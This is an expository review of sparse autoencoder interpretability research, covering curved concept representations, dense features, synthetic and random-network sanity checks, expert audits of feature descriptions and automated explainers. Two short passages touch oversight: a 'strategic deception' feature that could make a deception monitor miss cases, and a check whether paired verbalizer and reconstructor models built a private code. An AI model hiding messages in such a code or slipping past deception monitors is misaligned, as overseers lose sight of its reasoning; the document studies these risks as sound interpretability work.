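A concept without its own feature can still distort the feature for another concept. If a dictionary has a feature for dogs but none for labradors, Dorrell's conditions require its "dog" direction to tilt toward the model's "labrador" direction, even if the model represents the two concepts at right angles. The feature could be active on exactly the right passages and still have the wrong direction, so strengthening it would always add a little "labrador" too.

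### Concepts that lie on a curve

So far, each concept has had its own direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found concepts that need at least two dimensions. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and so do the months. They call such a representation irreducible if no choice of axes divides it into two independent parts, or into two parts that never occur together. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, because each nearly determines the other, whereas latitude and longitude might be independent.

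A dictionary could cover the circle's plane with a few directions, but most days would need two active features. Adding directions around the circle reduces the total activation. Suppose a dictionary has five evenly spaced directions for seven evenly spaced days, with the first direction pointing at Monday. To reconstruct the days exactly, the third feature needs an activation of 0.54 on Wednesday, 0.93 on Thursday and 0.19 on Friday, and none on the other days. This uneven pattern arises only because five directions don't line up with seven days, but an explainer that looked at this feature alone might search for a property that Thursday shares with Wednesday and hardly at all with Friday.

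Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained dictionaries on points from an artificial circle and found that adding features, even dozens of them, could keep lowering the loss. They worry that a few common curves might use up features that could have represented rarer concepts. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct concepts, because most of the other features went to a single curved concept. But when the artificial points also varied in their distance from the center, the dictionaries no longer split the shape among many features. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real models.

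Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied curved concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, including days, years, temperatures and colors. They distinguish three outcomes. In capture, a small, fixed group of features spans the whole curve. In shattering, each feature covers its own section of the curve, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many overlapping features cover the curve, and no small group is enough. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder and kept only those that reconstructed the activations well. On average, a good reconstruction of a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions, so they classify current dictionaries as diluted.

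Most dictionaries represented years with some features for the decade and others for the last digit. A last-digit feature might be active on 1914, 1924 and 1934, and an explainer that looked for a historical connection between those years would find none.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that dilution explains why automated descriptions of single features fail or assign a meaning the feature doesn't have. They also suggest that it could make features unstable across training runs, because the same curve can be divided in many equally good ways. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments on Llama mainly show that fragmentation occurs.

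If the pieces make sense only together, researchers need a way to find features that belong to the same curve. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that this didn't recover the groups for colors, days and temperature, because features on different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. They got better results by looking at which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. With this method, they also found a curve they hadn't looked for, related to the amount of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. The concept is familiar, even though no single feature represented it. They still consider the method unreliable because many features respond to several things at once.

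However, a model does not necessarily use a curve in its activations as a unit. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August by adding the numbers in base 10, then converting the result back to a position on the circle in late layers. Engels and colleagues had earlier reported that related models use the circles themselves for such calculations.

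The weekday circle may not be continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around it in an early layer of the same model. The effect on later layers changed slowly near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. The space between days doesn't seem to represent the time of day either. Naming a clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activations along the circle also hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Bhalla and colleagues had seen smooth changes between days, but they intervened in a later layer, where Gupta and colleagues also found a smoother response.

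If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven features with one day each would accurately describe how the model represents weekdays, but the five-direction dictionary would still be a distortion. Whether a fragment counts as a dictionary failure therefore depends on the units the model uses, which we can't tell from the shape of the activations alone.

### The dispute over dense features

Dense features are active on more than about 10% of tokens, which is strange in a dictionary designed to be sparse. Many have no obvious theme, so researchers have suspected that they are artifacts of training. Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions.

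Dorrell derives these pairs from the loss. Suppose a model tracks a word's position in its sentence on a scale from 0 to 4, with each value equally common. If the offset $c$ is 0, one feature can represent the other values, and the total activation over the five values is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. If the offset is 2, the dictionary needs one feature for higher values and another, pointing the opposite way, for lower ones, but the total is only 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 6.

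The best offset is the median, which minimizes the total distance to the values. If more than half the tokens have the lowest value, the median is that value and one feature is enough. Otherwise, the best solution uses two opposed features, and adding more doesn't help. This threshold holds when $\lambda$ is small. The two-feature solution fits the observation that dense features are rarely active on more than half of tokens, since each feature covers only one side of the median.

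Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense features often reflect something real in the model. They took the dense features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, removed all the directions these features span from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left, which had very few dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features still appeared. This shows that the dense features come from something in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

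Sun and colleagues also have evidence that the model uses some pairs of dense features. Removing one pair in a late layer makes the model's predictions more confident, largely through the step that rescales activations before the output. Explainers that read only the passages where the features are active would have trouble discovering this. Other dense features track a token's distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, or make next words that begin with a certain letter more likely.

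The hardest features to describe are those that Sun and colleagues call context-binding features. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened each feature in the pair and asked a language model judge which feature's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge was unsure only 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, but 71% of the time when they came from other texts. The model may use the pair as a temporary label for whatever is under discussion. If so, an explainer that looks for one fixed topic will fail, even though "the current topic" is an ordinary idea. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pair represents a general property that people find hard to interpret, which would make it a candidate for a novel concept.

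Dorrell's account and that of Sun and colleagues can both be right, because they explain different things. The model contains a quantity that is almost always present, and the dictionary's training loss splits it into two features that point in opposite directions. Neither feature needs to be a separate concept in the model.

When there are several such quantities, it is also unclear whether the dictionary finds the right ones. Suppose a model always tracks both sentence position and confidence. A dictionary can reconstruct the activations as well from two mixtures of these quantities as from the quantities themselves, so a pair could represent "late in the sentence and fairly confident" even if the model never uses that combination. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It would also explain why, as *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports, dictionaries trained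 from different seeds find the same space of dense features but not the same individual features. A researcher who tested each feature separately would dismiss all of them and miss the real signal they share.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. So the evidence supports taking dense features seriously as a group, but not assuming that any particular one is a unit of the model.

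### Testing whether a dictionary fits its data

Dorrell's condition can also serve as a test. A dictionary should contain no feature that appears only alongside another in the texts used to train it. Such features can occur in other texts because the dictionary was never optimal for them.

Dorrell tried this with a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of sufficiently active features broke the pairwise condition on new samples from the web texts used for training. There were also no violations on other English collections, but some appeared on French, German and computer code. Dorrell then applied the dictionary to layers it had not been trained on. There were no violations at layers 7 or 9, but there were 22 at layer 6 and 146 at layer 4. Layer 10 had only 3, although the dictionary no longer gave a usable reconstruction there.

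The violations show that a feature can look strange on unfamiliar data. On English text, one feature responds to foreign words, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French Wikipedia, it is active on so much of the text that a feature for English words like "as" and "like" never appears without it. In Python code, a feature that normally responds to islands and beaches is active inside nested indentation, always together with a feature for stray spaces. A researcher who saw only the code might look for a connection between programming and the coast.

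If an odd feature violates the condition on some collection of texts, the dictionary is not optimal for those texts. The researcher then can't assume that the odd pattern is one of the model's concepts, and should check whether the feature is readable on the dictionary's own training data. In Dorrell's example, "islands and beaches" would explain the odd pattern.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. The condition is necessary for an optimal dictionary but not sufficient, and a single token can satisfy it for a pair of features. Dorrell also tested larger sets of features only selectively, and left out the rarest features because they have too few activations to judge. Most importantly, absorption and splitting are ways of satisfying the condition. The "sta" feature that doesn't fire on "state" would pass, so an unreadable feature that fits the training data well could still be a product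 of the loss.

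## Tests on synthetic data, random networks and random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers have set up cases where they know the answer. Some invent the features and see whether a dictionary finds them. Others replace the network, or part of the dictionary, with random numbers and see whether the usual scores drop.

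### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. They made each artificial activation by adding about 20 of these at varying strengths, then trained sparse autoencoders of four common designs on these activations. Each autoencoder had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, matching how the data was made.

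In the simpler version, all the features were equally common. Three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, recovered 99.9% of the features.

The more realistic version had a few common features and many rare ones. The most common were active in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common.

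A rough calculation shows how this can happen. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to how often it is active. The frequencies in this experiment are spread evenly over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $f$ of the features accounts for about this share of the variance:

$$1 - 10^{-4.3f}$$

By this calculation, the most common 8% account for 55% of the variance and the most common half account for more than 99%. A dictionary could therefore miss the other half and lose less than 1% of the variance.

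The concepts we lack may well be rare, since people would probably have noticed a distinction that came up in every other sentence. Rare concepts are also the ones a dictionary is most likely to miss or mix with others, which makes novel concepts harder to find. If each recovered feature took up one place in the dictionary, about 2,900 of the 3,200 places held directions that matched nothing. These directions still become active and help with reconstruction, so an explainer working on a real model would be asked to describe directions like them.

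Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations than from this synthetic data. The artificial features were independent, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test with such correlations. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and most of the features belong to trees in which a specific feature can be active only when its more general parent is. The paper's dictionaries had 4,096 features.

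The best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a feature misses cases of its concept or is active on other things. Probes trained with the right labels averaged 0.974, which shows that the information was present. Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature quality. The design that explained the most variance had some of the worst features because it exploited accidental overlaps between directions.

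The 0.88 score and the 7–9% figure measure different things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare each feature in the dictionary with its closest true feature, so a true feature missing from the dictionary does not lower the score. Their rarest features are also active in about one in 2,000 activations, over 100 times as often as the rarest in the other test. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on this benchmark, TopK again did best, and the others matched the true features poorly despite explaining at least 77% of the variance.

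Synthetic tests can also show whether a measure of dictionary quality works. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) included a perfect dictionary, made from the true features. It ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on a standard measure of whether removing features can correct a biased classifier. Another measure uses the accuracy of a probe trained on a handful of features to detect a known property. With 16 features, the probes were over 99% accurate for almost every dictionary, although the average cosine between the dictionaries' directions and the true ones ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

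Synthetic data can't be used to check description scores, because an artificial feature has no meaning to describe. It also assumes that every feature is a straight direction, which the weekday circle calls into question. The design that performs best on synthetic data may not perform best on real data. For example, TopK lost its advantage when Korznikov and colleagues tested it on a language model.

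### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary dictionaries alongside three crippled versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** every feature keeps a random direction throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** directions can change, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only each feature's threshold and direction.

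These baseline versions scored about as well as fully trained dictionaries on the usual tests, though they should have done badly if those tests measure whether a dictionary has learned the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues report description scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. On probing, which tests how well the single best feature detects a property such as sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained dictionaries 0.72. On editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained dictionaries 0.72. The editing test replaces part of the representation of "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo", then checks that the model places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

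These comparisons don't all use the same baseline, however. For one design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random dictionary matched the trained one on everything. The frozen decoder did well on probing and badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse.

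The baselines can also learn more than their names suggest. A description score depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it learns normally in both versions with a frozen decoder. When the encoder was the random part, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7.

The limit on the soft-frozen directions is also looser than it looks. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of a given true feature. But suppose a random direction $r$ starts at right angles to a true feature $t$, as it nearly always will in 2,304 dimensions. Training can then turn it into $0.8r + 0.6t$, which stays within the limit but has a cosine of 0.6 with $t$, and so would be a noisy version of a real unit. With the limit tightened to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with $t$, the editing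 score fell from 0.73 to 0.68.

Chanin repeatedly tested one fixed dictionary for the same layer of Gemma, changing only the random choices in the tests. Two description scores had to differ by at least 0.016 to count as reliably different, and two probing scores by 0.035. By that standard, the remaining gap of 0.03 in description scores is small but probably real, while the same gap in probing could be noise. Across three layers of two models, fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, in 21 of 30 for probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. So training usually helps, but by much less than we would expect if these tests could distinguish the model's own units from random directions.

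The baselines succeed partly because the dictionaries are so large. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 features, and the probing test picks whichever one best separates the examples, so some random feature will track sentiment fairly well by luck. An edit that does nothing can also score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than chance, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version.

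Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate dictionaries, "not a verdict against SAEs". That seems right. The results show that a dictionary can pass the standard tests even when many of its directions are largely or entirely random, but they don't show that trained features are arbitrary.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A more drastic control removes most or all of what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version, they redrew all the weights at random but kept each weight table's average and spread. In another, they did the same but kept the learned token vectors. A third used the model's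 weights from before training.

They also ran a control in which the trained model receives a new random vector each time a token such as "papers" appears, so no description should work.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each dictionary, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions with fuzzing tests. The score is the probability that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The randomized versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between trained and randomized networks. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high description scores for a random GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the dictionary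 was trained from another seed.

One measure did separate the networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each token $t$, and from these the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

| Network | Description scores | Entropy |
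|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Rises in later layers |
| Randomized | Often similar to trained | Low, with features active on one or a few tokens |
| Fresh vector for each occurrence | Near chance | High |

Random networks have features for single tokens because every occurrence of a token such as "papers" enters the network as the same vector, and random weights scramble that vector in much the same way each time. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$. Multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$, which records which directions are present, is as sparse as before. In some of their toy experiments, random networks also made their inputs look sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in language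 models.

### What defenders say

Defenders of sparse autoencoders made a similar point about single tokens when the results came out. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter notes that "active on this token" is the easiest kind of description to write and test, so a random network can score well with uninteresting features. The commenter also points to a feature in a trained model that tracks a token's position, and says no dictionary for a random network would contain one.

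When Heap and colleagues plotted features individually, they found a difference that doesn't show up in the average scores. In the randomized networks, descriptions clearly got worse as features covered more tokens. The trained network had an additional group of features that covered many tokens and still had good descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores can't establish that dictionaries learn something from trained models, not that dictionaries learn nothing.

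The type of data matters too. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess-playing models, where dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a knight fork is an arrangement of several pieces, so it isn't directly present in a network's input the way "papers" is.

The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 experiment on a small model with random weights. Many features responded to single tokens. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognizable contexts, such as code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. Anthropic concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone, which is a fair reply to the claim that dictionaries only reflect their data.

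But those uninterpretable features could also be mistaken for novel concepts. Each one was active in recognizable places for no reason that people could state, which is how a novel concept would look, yet the network had learned nothing and so had no concepts.

Some features from random networks get bad descriptions even when there is an obvious good one. In a randomized Pythia model, the strongest examples for one feature were all occurrences of "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. For another feature, whose top examples all involved the token "lat", the explainer gave "common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Someone who saw only these vague descriptions might suspect a subtle concept behind them, although the top examples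 for each feature simply shared a short string of letters.

### Features of the model or features of the text

If a dictionary can find a feature for "papers" in a network that has learned nothing, some of its features must come from the text that researchers feed through the network. This could also happen with a trained model. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a thought experiment in which a company trains a language model on text that leaves out Wikipedia. Researchers then train a dictionary on the model's activations, using text that includes Wikipedia. The dictionary will probably contain features for Wikipedia's citation format or its neutral style, because such features help to compress the activations. But the model was not trained on Wikipedia, so its training would not have led it to set aside a direction for either.

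In the post's second example, a dictionary trained while a model plays strategy games might find a "strategic deception" feature. The model may have no such unit and instead work with something broader, such as "power dynamics". The cases of deception in those games may just happen to lie close together. Anyone who used the feature to watch for deception would then miss cases that looked different.

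The post's author worries less about the opposite problem, where the dictionary misses a concept because it is absent from the dictionary's training text, since the model's feature still exists. Both problems matter to people looking for novel concepts. A strange mixture of texts could produce a strange feature that the model doesn't use, and a narrow collection could leave out the few texts in which a novel concept appears.

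Training the dictionary on the model's own training text would fix the Wikipedia example but not the general problem, because a pattern can be common in that text without being a unit the model computes with. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to avoid external datasets. A randomized copy of the model offers a partial check. If running the same text through it produces a similar feature, then the text and the network's basic structure are enough to produce that feature. The trained model might still use the feature, since marking the current word as "papers", for example, is presumably useful to it.

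The post also proposes a stricter test, in which someone sees five real features and five invented ones with similar properties and must identify the real ones without consulting the dataset. This should be possible if the model's weights treat its own features specially. The author suggests that they might, because theories of how networks compute with overlapping directions predict that a network will suppress noise around the directions it uses.

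### Which baseline each test needs

Random networks and partly random dictionaries produce some features with good descriptions and some with bad ones, so a good description doesn't prove that a feature is a unit of the model, and a bad one doesn't suggest a novel concept. Suppose explainers fail on 30 out of 100 features from a trained network and on 30 out of 100 from a randomized copy. These failures give no reason to think that the trained network has concepts we lack. If explainers failed on 45 of the trained network's features, the extra 15 would need explaining, but they could still be familiar concepts that were harder to describe than single tokens.

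Other kinds of evidence have the same weakness unless researchers know what score to expect by chance. The right comparison depends on the test:

| Test | Random baseline | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert audit** | Features from a randomized network, mixed in without the experts' knowledge | Seeing a subtle pattern in noise |
| **Replication** | Similarity between dictionaries of random directions, and between dictionaries trained on a randomized network | Counting chance matches, or features that come from the text |
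| **Intervention** | Changes of the same size along random directions and along features from a frozen dictionary | Mistaking general disruption for a specific effect |
| **Prediction** | The best features from an equally large random dictionary, chosen in the same way | Crediting a feature for winning a search among thousands |
| **Teaching** | Features from a randomized network, and passages with shuffled labels | Taking success at spotting a single word, or a lucky guess, for a new concept |

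In replication tests, the similarity expected by chance depends on the number of directions and dimensions. A random direction's closest match among 3,200 others in 100 dimensions will have a cosine similarity of about 0.35. Among 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the figure drops to about 0.09. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore be no evidence of replication in the first case but strong evidence in the second. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every such score with its own random baseline. In some low-compute runs, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between dictionaries was still within 1.5% of chance.

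The baseline features also need to be active about as often as the candidate, and on about as many different tokens. Most features of a random network are active on one or a few tokens, while an unreadable feature is usually active on many. People would learn to recognize the "papers" feature within minutes, so it would be a poor comparison for a candidate that is active on contracts, folk tales and bug reports. Researchers should report where the candidate falls among its matched controls, since a difference that matters for one feature in a thousand would not show up in an average.

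## Audits of features with poor descriptions

In most studies, one language model writes a feature's description, another scores it, and nobody looks at the result. Some researchers have re-examined the features with human experts or better explainers to see what the first descriptions missed.

### Three experts and one dictionary

The dictionary that Kim and colleagues asked three experts to audit comes from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For every feature, the experts could read 20 passages, chosen to cover weak as well as strong activation. They could also compare descriptions by three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and see which phrases the explainers agreed on. The work had three stages:

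1. Compare pairs of features with similar directions, and mark the pairs that divide one concept arbitrarily.
2. Read the passages for each remaining feature, and decide whether the descriptions fit.
3. If they don't fit, decide whether the explainers missed a pattern or there was none to find.

Each expert spent about two hours on this and made between 138 and 168 judgments. A classifier learned from each expert's judgments and sorted the rest of the 16,384 features:

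| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy activation (no coherent pattern) | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Explainers missed a pattern in the wording | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Explainers missed a pattern in the context | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Arbitrary split | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Together, the two kinds of explainer miss make up 5% to 9% of the dictionary. The experts found few arbitrary splits, although they looked only among pairs of features with similar directions. Expert 1 found a real version of the "sta" and "state" example. One feature was active on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Both descriptions were accurate, so the expert noticed the problem only when reading them side by side.

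### How far to trust the labels

Nearly all of these labels come from the classifier. The experts themselves judged only 16, 20 and 25 features to be noisy, and from these examples the classifier labelled more than 7,000 features as noisy in each sorting. For explainer misses, it had only 5, 9 and 6 examples. That may be why the explainer missed a pattern in the wording for 70 features in Expert 1's sorting but 1,187 in Expert 2's.

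To check the labels, one of the researchers and the model Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. They took about two minutes per feature. Kim and colleagues then calculated an F1 score for each of the five categories and averaged them:

| Labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on scores, no human judgment | 0.36 |
| One expert's full sorting | 0.37–0.41 |
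| One expert's own judgments only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's classifier only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined score is higher mainly because it uses a person's label for all 233 features. It therefore measures how well people did and provides little information about the other 16,000 features. The classifier may do better on those, since the system was designed to give the experts many ambiguous cases.

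The experts also disagreed to some extent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained rather than noisy, the distinction that matters most for finding unreadable features.

Even so, the experts found noise that the scores had not revealed. Across their sortings, they recognized 67% to 87% of the noisy features, while the fixed rule recognized only 10% and accepted 58% as well explained. It seems safe to conclude that a large part of this dictionary has no pattern that people readily see, but the shares of the rarer categories are much less certain.

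### What "noisy" can hide

An expert called a feature noisy after looking at 20 passages, usually for about a minute, and seeing no coherent pattern. Novel concepts would therefore fall into this category, as would familiar patterns that are hard to spot or don't appear in the passages. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that features best described by their effect on the output, and features with several meanings, may need a category of their own.

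If we take the labels at face value, explainer failures make up at least 5% to 9% of the dictionary, and novel concepts make up at most about 45%, not counting any with acceptable descriptions. The second limit is too loose to be very useful, because the true figure could be as low as zero and the audit gives no reason to favor any number in that range. The experts also saw no features from a randomized network, so we don't know how often they would have found a pattern in features that had none.

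A second look sometimes changed an expert's mind. The explainers had suggested "missing" as the description of one feature. Expert 2 searched the passages for this idea, found few matches and rejected the description. In the third stage, the expert noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and accepted the description. The same expert reversed two more judgments in this way. Kim and colleagues think Expert 2 at first misjudged these descriptions because the expert read them before the passages, which the other two experts did not do.

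Expert 1 had the opposite experience with another feature. The expert couldn't find a concept in the passages and tried one of the explainers' phrases, "careful examination of records", but several passages didn't fit it. More passages of the same kind might not have helped. Expert 3 asked for a way to type in new text and see whether a feature activated. This would settle many questions that a fixed set of examples can't.

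### Explainers that run experiments

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model test its own explanations of features. The system uses GPT-5 in several roles. It starts with the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a test sentence, runs the sentence through the model being studied, and measures the feature's activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the remaining explanations.

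A feature in Qwen3-4B shows why it helps to test descriptions on new inputs. Neuronpedia described it as "English negative contractions using 'n't'", which probably fits every passage an explainer would read. But the feature responds to "can't", and its activation was zero when SAGE tried "won't" and "don't".

In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of feedback to train an explainer that receives a feature's direction instead of example passages. They first trained it to reproduce Neuronpedia descriptions, then had it write several candidate descriptions for each new feature. Another model wrote texts to match each candidate, and they measured how strongly these texts activated the feature. They then trained the explainer to prefer the candidate whose texts activated the feature most strongly over one that sounded plausible but did worse, and repeated the process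 with the improved explainer.

Both groups report generative accuracy. A language model writes new sentences from a description alone, and the score is the share of sentences that activate the feature strongly. Han and colleagues set the threshold at half the highest activation in the original ten passages. The averages below weight every tested layer equally:

| Test | Explainer | Average | Range across layers |
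|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 12 layers in 3 models | Neuronpedia method with GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.09–0.75 |
| | SAGE | 0.59 | 0.23–0.97 |
| He and colleagues, 6 layers in 3 models | Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o mini) | 0.27 | 0.16–0.38 |
| | Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 0.41 | 0.19–0.54 |
| | Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.19–0.56 |
| | SAEExplainer | 0.49 | 0.27–0.58 |

Much of the improvement in the second test came from using a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading passages in the ordinary way, raised the average from 0.27 to 0.43, and the special training added another 0.06. GPT-4o mini was one of the three explainers in the audit by Kim and colleagues, so stronger explainers would probably have made fewer of the mistakes the experts caught.

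These gains don't show how many unreadable features became readable, because neither group selected features for their bad descriptions. Han and colleagues also tested only ten features per layer. Many of the improvements replaced a vague description with a precise one. Neuronpedia's description of one feature in the layer that Kim and colleagues audited was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from it didn't activate the feature. The trained explainer's description named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A text based on that description produced an activation of 136, compared with the highest value of 81 on Neuronpedia.

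Vague descriptions can still predict well where a feature is active. With Neuronpedia's method, the correlation between predicted and true activations already averaged 0.64, and SAGE raised it only to 0.71. Here too, vague descriptions may score well because the test passages are easy.

The best explainer in each test failed on 40% to 50% of sentences on average, and in two layers of Qwen3-4B, SAGE succeeded only 23% and 28% of the time. Some of those descriptions may be wrong, while others may be right about a feature that needs several paragraphs of context, which a short test sentence can't provide. He et al. also found that their explainer did worse halfway through Gemma 2 9B than at 30% of its depth, and suspect that features in the middle layers are inherently harder to put into words. That would fit novel concepts and familiar but more abstract concepts equally well.

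The recovered features in the published examples all represented ordinary things, such as locks in computer code or film titles containing "Hates". Like some other methods, this one can find only familiar concepts, so we should expect this result whether or not novel ones exist.

### Failing to think of the right description

An explainer has to generate a description before it can test it. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) measured these two steps separately. They used whole activations instead of dictionary features, and 2,400 prompts that refer to a concept only indirectly. For example, a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light should make the model represent "black hole" before it answers "event horizon".

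Gong and colleagues' method first proposes phrases, then ranks them by how well they match the activation. Across five models and two versions of the method, the right concept reached the top ten in 23% to 62% of cases. When they added the right concept to the list of candidates, the figure rose to between 80% and 99%. Most failures therefore happened because the method never proposed the right phrase, which it would otherwise have ranked in the top ten.

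If the same holds for dictionary features, many explainer failures could be fixed by proposing more candidates. Researchers could also check an unreadable feature by scoring it against a very large list of existing concepts, including technical and obscure ones. A novel concept should match none of them well, although the same is true of a familiar concept missing from the list.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

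A natural language autoencoder tests a description by trying to recover the original activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation $\hat h$. Both start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

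$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. After initial training on summaries written by another model, the pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised their scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The two models could have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. This gives some support to the view that much of what a model represents can be expressed in human language.

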